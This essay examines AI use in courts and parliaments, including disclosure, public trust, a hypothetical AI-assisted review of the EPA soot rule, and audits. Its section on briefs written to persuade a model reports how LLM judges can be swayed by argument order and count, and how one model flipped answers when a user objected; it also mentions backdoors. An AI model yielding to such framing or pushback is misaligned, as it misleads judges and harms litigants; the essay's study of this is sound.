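*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) discusses an experiment with research abstracts that points in the other direction. Readers who got no statement about AI speculated about where the text came from, while a statement ended the speculation and increased trust. The results are compatible if the effect of disclosure depends on what readers already suspect. A judge's statement that "I used AI to summarise the file" would worry someone who assumed the judge wrote every word, but reassure someone who suspected that AI had written the whole ruling. As more people come to suspect AI use in any official document, saying nothing about it should become less attractive.

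Politicians don't seem to have reached that point. Researchers in Sweden and Scotland trained software to detect AI-written text in parliamentary motions, the short proposals that members submit for debate. Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* reports that around 300 Swedish motions in the last session were written with a chatbot's help. Holyrood's *AI use is on the up by MPs* (2026) reports that AI use in British motions had quadrupled in four years and that none of the members involved had disclosed it. The detectors make mistakes, so these numbers are estimates.

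Members have reason to keep quiet about using AI. The Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat had publicly criticised colleagues for drafting speeches with ChatGPT, according to *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?*, and *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites research which found that citizens value authenticity in politicians even above competence and integrity. But fear of voters may not be the only reason for their silence. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* cites a survey of 777 researchers in which some respondents apparently kept quiet about using AI because they considered their use appropriate and normal. Members who use a chatbot as they would a spellchecker may likewise not feel that they are hiding anything.

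Federal judges are not elected, but a judge who discloses that she used AI gives the losing side something to attack. If her colleagues disclose nothing, she also looks like the only one who needed help. If she stays silent too, probably nobody will find out. Requiring every judge in a court to disclose AI use would remove most of this disadvantage, because litigants would no longer compare one candid judge with others who seem to work unaided.

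The rule would have to require some detail, such as which exhibits and cases the judge read herself. The experiments on brief review suggest that the statement "a judge reviewed the AI's recommendation" reassures people whether she spent five hours on it or five minutes. If that statement were enough, the judge who checked least would save the most time and lose no public trust. If she had to list what she read, a judge who spent five minutes would at least be embarrassed to write it.

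### How much should acceptance count?

A court can't judge from public approval whether its checks are sound. People accept a brief review about as readily as a thorough one, and they may also reject a good use of AI. Suppose the judge in the grounded airline's case finds the three pages that contradict the agency with the help of software, while another judge relies on her own expertise and misses them. If participants in the study by Fine and colleagues reacted as they did to bail and sentencing decisions, they would think slightly better of the judge who missed the pages.

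Approval can also rise without any change in the decision. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) used an AI interviewer to collect people's experiences of policy questions, then displayed them alongside predictions of how much support a policy would get. In a randomised experiment with 181 people, the display increased trust and perceived legitimacy, even though every participant faced decisions that went against their preferences. Helping people on the losing side understand why others disagree is valuable in a democracy, but a government could use the same display to make people content with a decision it had never reconsidered.

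Attitudes may also change as people get used to the technology. The first experiments on John Smith predate ChatGPT, as does a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 56 percent of Americans found risk scores for parole unacceptable and 42 percent found them acceptable. But the studies from 2025 and 2026 still found that people consider an algorithm on its own less fair, so familiarity has not clearly changed their views. Fine and colleagues found that participants who thought judges trusted AI also trusted it more themselves, and they conclude that judges' endorsement could shape public opinion. But they did not vary what participants believed about judges, and people who like AI may assume that judges do too.

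The conditions in all these studies also differed from those in a real courtroom. In the larger John Smith study, about one in five participants could not correctly say afterwards whether Smith had received a hearing. A real defendant would remember, so the stories probably understate how much a hearing matters to the person who gets one. More importantly for a check on the executive, the main experiments dealt with bail, sentencing and private arbitration. They didn't test whether people would support a court against the president if AI had helped write the ruling. Researchers could find out by telling participants that a court had overturned a presidential order, varying how the judge used AI, and asking whether the president should obey.

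The best argument for taking public opinion seriously is that a court has no force of its own. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia point to research showing that people obey the law partly because they see it as fair. Fine and colleagues add that a court without legitimacy may struggle to enforce its decisions, especially unpopular ones. If a president refused to return the airline's planes to service because "a chatbot wrote the ruling", the court's power would depend on how many people believed him and thought it a good excuse. It would not help much that the judge had checked every page. Steven Pickering makes a similar point about parliaments in Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI*: "AI may be fast, but democracy depends on consent."

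This is a good reason for courts to keep the public's confidence and avoid uses of AI that are defensible but look terrible, but it doesn't do much to justify checking only as much as the public demands. One could reply that people will lose confidence in a hollow check once they learn how little the judge does. The experiments only partly support that, since some participants knew the review was brief and accepted it anyway. But nobody had shown them what a brief review can miss, and they might have answered differently after reading about Prakong Thanthima, whose hearing notice went to a closed sweatshop.

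Even lasting public approval would not release a judge from her duty to the losing party. He is entitled to have her consider his case, and seven thousand strangers who are content with a quick look can't waive that right for him. Legislators differ from judges because they get their authority from voters. If the people of Porto Alegre re-elected Rosário knowing how he had written the law on water meters, that would answer much of the complaint against him. British voters can't give their MPs the same endorsement while the MPs don't disclose their use of AI.

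## Reviewing a federal air-pollution rule with AI: a worked case

A court that reviews the executive has to work through the record, whatever the public would accept. According to the oversight-lag argument, courts need AI to do this in time. We can test that claim on a single large regulation.

In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lowered the annual limit on fine particles in the air, often called soot, from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9. Caputo treats the rule as an example of government that outsiders can no longer follow. He says the EPA took three years to change one number, processed 700,000 comments and wrote a 200-page preamble, although the law requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose.

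Twenty-five Republican-led states and several business groups sued. In 2025 the EPA, now under President Trump, sided with them and asked the court to strike down its own rule. On 26 June 2026 three judges of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, unanimously upheld the limit (AP, 2026).

The main disputes were about law, and answering them didn't require reading 700,000 comments. King (2026) reported in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* that the judges rejected claims that the EPA lacked the power to issue the rule and that concerns about environmental justice had tainted it. The EPA also argued that it should have weighed the costs. According to The Coffman Chronicle's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump EPA Bid to Abandon Biden Soot Pollution Rule*, the judges held that this would conflict with binding precedent, because the Clean Air Act bases these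 limits on public health.

### How long would the record take to read?

The estimate below takes the number of comments and the length of the preamble from Caputo. Everything else in it is an assumption.

| Part of the record | Amount | Pace | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | 200 pages | 6 minutes a page | 20 |
| Scientific and economic documents | 10,000 pages | 3 minutes a page | 500 |
| Detailed comments | 7,000, of 10 pages each | 2 minutes a page | 2,333 |
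| Form letters and other short comments | 693,000 | 30 seconds each | 5,775 |

The total is about 8,600 hours, or more than four years of full-time work for one judge. Form letters account for two-thirds of that time, but the rest would still take her nearly a year and a half.

No court reads everything, however. Lawyers cite the passages that help their side, and judges read those. If the briefs run to 500 pages and the cited passages to 2,000, a judge could read them and the preamble in about 110 hours, or less than three weeks. Comparing AI with reading everything therefore makes the case for it look much stronger than comparing it with what judges do.

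Two parts of the case still hold after this comparison. If agencies used AI to issue ten such rules at once, a judge who heard all the challenges would need 1,100 hours, more than half a working year. The lawyers also cite only what suits their clients, so an important comment that helps neither side may never reach the judge.

A faster decision could have mattered for the soot rule too. The court ruled more than two years after the rule was published, and a decision within ten months would have come before the administration changed. But three weeks of reading accounts for little of that delay.

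### An AI-assisted review, step by step

This example is hypothetical and does not describe how the D.C. Circuit worked. Suppose the court runs its own model on the whole record, and every answer links to the original page.

The judge reads the briefs herself and writes down the questions she has to decide before asking the model whether she has missed any.

She then turns to the legal question of whether the EPA had to weigh costs. The answer depends on a few sentences of the Clean Air Act and some earlier rulings, chiefly one from 2001 in which the Supreme Court held that the agency may not consider costs when it sets these limits. The model can find the rulings in seconds, but she reads them herself in an afternoon and decides what they mean.

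The judge next turns to the comments, because the Clean Air Act generally lets a court consider an objection only if somebody raised it during the comment period. If the model finds a comment that raised the objection, she can read it and settle the point in minutes. If the model finds none, she can't confirm this without reading every comment, the same difficulty as in the grounded airline's case. She could treat the answer as provisional and give the objecting party a week to produce a comment that the search missed.

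An agency must also respond to significant objections. The model could sort the detailed comments into, say, 150 groups and pair each group with the EPA's reply in the preamble. If the judge spent 20 minutes on each group, reading a typical comment and the reply, she would finish in 50 hours. She would still have to decide which objections were significant and whether the EPA answered them, because a passage can mention an objection without answering it.

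The scientific evidence is harder to summarise fairly. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that the EPA's scientific advisers all considered the old limit of 12 inadequate. A majority favoured a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority one between 10 and 11. A model could truthfully write that the advisers supported a limit between 8 and 11, but that would hide the disagreement. The judge has to decide whether the EPA reasonably explained why it chose 9 over the minority's range, not whether 9 is the best number, so she should read what the minority wrote.

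Finally, she decides what to order. If the EPA had ignored an important objection, she could strike down the rule, or send it back to the agency while leaving it in force. Her choice would depend on how serious the mistake was and who would suffer in the meantime.

AI has made this review more thorough, but it takes about 160 hours, 50 more than reading only what the lawyers cite. To save time, the judge would have to read the model's summary of the cited passages instead of the passages themselves. That could save up to 67 hours, but she would then rely on the model for most of the evidence in dispute.

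### Does a machine summary satisfy *Loper Bright*?

Under a 1984 ruling called *Chevron*, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts must now "exercise their independent judgment" on whether an agency has acted within its legal authority, though they may still give weight to the agency's view if they find it persuasive.

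Some people see the ruling as a reason for courts to adopt AI. RealClearPolicy's *AI Tools for an Overburdened Regulatory System*, an opinion piece by the head of a healthcare financing consultancy, argues that software can compare a statute with an agency's rule and assess whether the statute permits the rule. The author wants neutral prompts and does not expect AI to replace courts. But *Loper Bright* requires judges to decide for themselves whether the statute permits the rule.

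*Loper Bright* was about deference to agencies, but a reading narrow enough to let judges defer to an AI model instead is hard to defend. Under *Chevron*, judges deferred to experts whom Congress had put in charge of the subject, whereas a model is a product whose maker has no authority over clean air. A judge who adopts a model's interpretation may also be deferring to the agency without noticing, because the rule's preamble contains the EPA's interpretation of the statute, and a summary of the record may repeat it.

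A judge who uses a summary can still meet the standard if it leads her to the statute and the main precedents and she reads them herself. These texts are short, so lack of time is a poor excuse for not reading them. The standard doesn't apply in the same way to scientific evidence, where courts mostly ask whether the agency's conclusion was reasonable. She can rely more on a summary there, provided that she reads the disputed passages herself.

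O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether courts should still defer to the executive if AI gives judges comparable expertise. On scientific questions they probably should for now, because a judge who overruled the EPA's scientists when a model's answer differed from theirs would be deferring to the model instead.

### Caputo's fourth settlement

Caputo wants AI to make government easier to check. His term for this is "scrutability", meaning that courts, legislators and the public can understand why an agency made a decision and identify who is responsible for it.

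In Caputo's history, American law has settled the relationship between expert agencies and their overseers three times: after the spread of the railways, during the New Deal of the 1930s, and when agencies began to rely on complex science and computers. Judges who could not evaluate the experts' conclusions checked their procedures instead, but the procedures accumulated until they were hard to understand too. Caputo sees *Loper Bright* as part of an attempt to make government easier to understand by reducing what agencies may do. He proposes a fourth settlement, which would let agencies remain sophisticated but use AI to help outsiders examine their work.

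He proposes three legal changes for agencies that use AI. If the EPA had a model sort the comments on its next soot rule, for example, the agency would have to add a Model and System Dossier to the official record. The dossier would cover what the model did, whether people reviewed its output, how it performed in tests, who was responsible for it and what the supplier kept secret. A town whose objection had disappeared could look up how often the model misfiled comments.

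A "material-model-change trigger" would apply if the EPA updated the model and the new version began treating residents' letters as duplicates. The agency would then have to give notice and explain the expected effects. If an update to a system that applies a rule changed the standard in practice, Caputo would require the agency to follow the procedure for amending the rule itself.

The third change is "deference to audit". If the EPA had tested and monitored the model properly and an independent body had verified this, a court would presume that the technical part of the agency's work was reasonable. Opponents could still win by proving a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed.

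### Would audits replace judgment with procedure?

One objection is that judges would end up reviewing paperwork about testing instead of the agency's decision. Caputo himself raises the related problem that he criticises procedure for stifling government and then proposes more of it. He answers that agencies and courts will have to adopt AI through the institutions they already have, which run on procedure. He also expects audits to take little work relative to what they cover, because checking is usually easier than producing and one audit can serve many decisions. Finally, he suggests that researchers may eventually be able to examine a model's aims and reasoning directly, so that courts could check the substance of decisions again.

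The answer about cost is the most convincing, and Caputo states what would disprove it. If auditing costs rise in step with the complexity of the systems, the Dossier will be another layer of paperwork. But a cheap audit doesn't show that the judge has exercised her judgment. Suppose an audit finds that the EPA's model files 98 percent of comments correctly. About 140 of 7,000 detailed comments would be misfiled, and she could not learn from the audit whether one of them contained the strongest objection to the rule. Inspecting a model's reasoning directly might help, but Caputo concedes that the techniques are new.

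It therefore makes sense for judges to defer to an audit on whether an agency's software works, since few judges could answer that alone. But an audit can't settle whether a limit of 9 protects people well enough, because that depends partly on how much risk they should have to bear. Caputo accepts this, warns against hiding such choices behind software, and would require agencies to identify them in the record.

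It also matters who does the auditing. Caputo suggests as auditors units inside the agencies, inspectors general, a central office that might sit in the White House, and the Government Accountability Office. Only the Government Accountability Office works for Congress. Three days after the soot ruling, the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that Congress could not bar the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The decision makes it harder to create an auditor within the executive branch whom the president cannot remove. A court should be slow to defer to an audit by someone who could be fired for its findings.

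### When the court and the agency use the same model

A court can rely on the executive without meaning to. In the soot case, the executive had taken both sides. The 2024 preamble defended the limit of 9, but an EPA spokeswoman later said the rule was not based on a full review of the available science, according to AP. *Court Upholds Life-Saving National Soot Air Quality Standard*, an Orlando Advocate article that presents the defenders' view, says the agency never disputed the science when it asked the court to strike down the rule. If the court's software searched the EPA's website as well as the record, it might present the spokeswoman's remark as evidence.

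Sharing an AI supplier with the EPA would make the court dependent in another way. Suppose 200 comments contain significant objections and the EPA's model misses 5 percent of them, which is ten. If the court's model also misses 5 percent but its mistakes are unrelated, both models would miss the same comment an average of once in every two such cases. If the court uses the same model in the same way, it would miss the same ten. With models from two companies, the number missed by both would probably fall in between, because developers train them on much of the same text.

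The executive could also influence the court's software through its buying power. The federal judiciary buys its own technology, but the executive is a far larger customer, and a supplier may build what the larger customer wants. The executive can also punish a supplier, as the Defense Department tried to do when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how anyone could be sure that the executive's own AI systems contain no "backdoors", hidden features that make a system misbehave under certain conditions. A court that bought its software through an executive contract would have to ask the same question. The court should at least control its own contract, settings and logs, and be able to change suppliers without losing its files.

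### Briefs written to persuade a model

Lawyers write for their readers, so if they suspect that a model will summarise their briefs or propose a ruling, they will start writing for the model. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much they might gain by doing so.

The study used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed, so that neither side was plainly right. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty judge set-ups, some of which used the same model with different amounts of time to reason, each read the facts and one argument per side, then decided the case. The two arguments always came from different models. Since the models arguing the cases were assigned their sides at random, each should have won about half the time if the quality of the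 argument made no difference.

The stronger advocate won between 58 and about 70 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 percent. Some of this influence is desirable, because hearing both sides is pointless if a judge can't be persuaded. Human judges respond to good advocates too, though the experiment did not measure how much. But a party that can afford the better writing tool would have an advantage that has little to do with the evidence about soot.

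The order of the arguments also mattered. Suttle and Lillis repeated the trials between two of the advocates with the order reversed, and the winner changed in 11 to 58 percent of them, depending on the model. The large commercial models changed their pick least often, in 11 to 18 percent of trials. Chance may explain some of these changes, because even without any arguments these models gave their usual answer only 89 to 97 percent of the time.

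A lawyer who knew which model a court used could exploit its biases. All four versions of the Qwen model favoured the side that made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. People might not notice what was persuading the model. Two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on only 100 of them. Neither rated GPT-4o's arguments the worst, although the model judges consistently found them the least persuasive.

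One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11 percent of trials when it received only an argument for the other side, but in 55 percent when the same argument came as a user's reply to its first answer. GPT-5.1 showed no such tendency. A judge who challenges a model's draft and sees it change its answer may therefore conclude that she was right when the model changed its answer only because a user objected. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may behave differently, so a court would have to test the model it uses.

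### Which safeguards would help?

A court could use a model from a different company than the agency did. It could also run each question twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, and treat a changed answer as a sign that the software can't help with that question. Both precautions are easy, but neither would catch a mistake that every model makes.

A court can estimate how reliable the software is by sampling the raw record. If a clerk reads 300 of the 7,000 detailed comments, chosen at random, and finds none in the wrong group, the court can be about 95 percent confident that the model misfiled no more than 1 percent. Up to 70 comments could still be misfiled, and the chance that the sample includes any particular one is only about 4 percent. Reading the sample would take 100 hours at the pace assumed earlier. Sampling makes more sense as a way to test a tool before a court adopts it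 than as a way to find a single important comment.

The parties are better at that search, so the court could give both sides its tool and let them correct its grouped list of objections, much as they can object to a magistrate judge's report. Some parties can afford better software and more experts than others, so equal access to the court's tool would help only partly. The method also needs someone to argue each side. After the EPA stopped defending its rule, several health and environmental groups and a coalition of states led by California kept defending it. If they had stopped too, nobody would have had a reason to correct a summary slanted against the rule.

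### Making the executive wait

A court that can't review a rule quickly can sometimes grant a stay, which puts the rule on hold until the court decides the case. To grant one, a judge needs only a provisional view of who is likely to win and who would be harmed by waiting. She can then take the time she needs for her final decision, instead of spending ten minutes on each file, as some members of the Board of Immigration Appeals did. She may be tempted to take her provisional view from an AI summary, but she can correct that view later if it turns out to be wrong.

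A stay would have been a poor choice for the soot rule. It could have kept the limit at 12 for more than two years, and the EPA had estimated that the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032. There was also little urgency to suspend the rule. Jones reports that the deadline for designating the areas that violate the limit falls in 2027, so the judges could deliberate while the rule stayed in force.

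Suspending government action is also no remedy when the government fails to act. Lawrence (2026), in *EPA's tougher soot standard upheld in court*, reported that litigation over carrying out the rule was continuing, with environmental groups accusing the EPA of stalling. In that situation, a court would have to order the agency to act by a set date.

Interim orders work best against actions that are fast, hard to reverse and harmful to particular people, when delay does little harm to others. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how courts can keep such orders effective against an executive that uses AI, but for some actions the answer may be fairly simple. Suppose an agency's software cancelled 40,000 people's disability payments in one night. A judge could not examine 40,000 files within days, even with AI, but she could order the payments to continue and require the agency to justify the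 cancellations in batches. The order would end for each batch once a person had properly reviewed it. The agency would then gain nothing by cancelling payments faster than people could review the cases.
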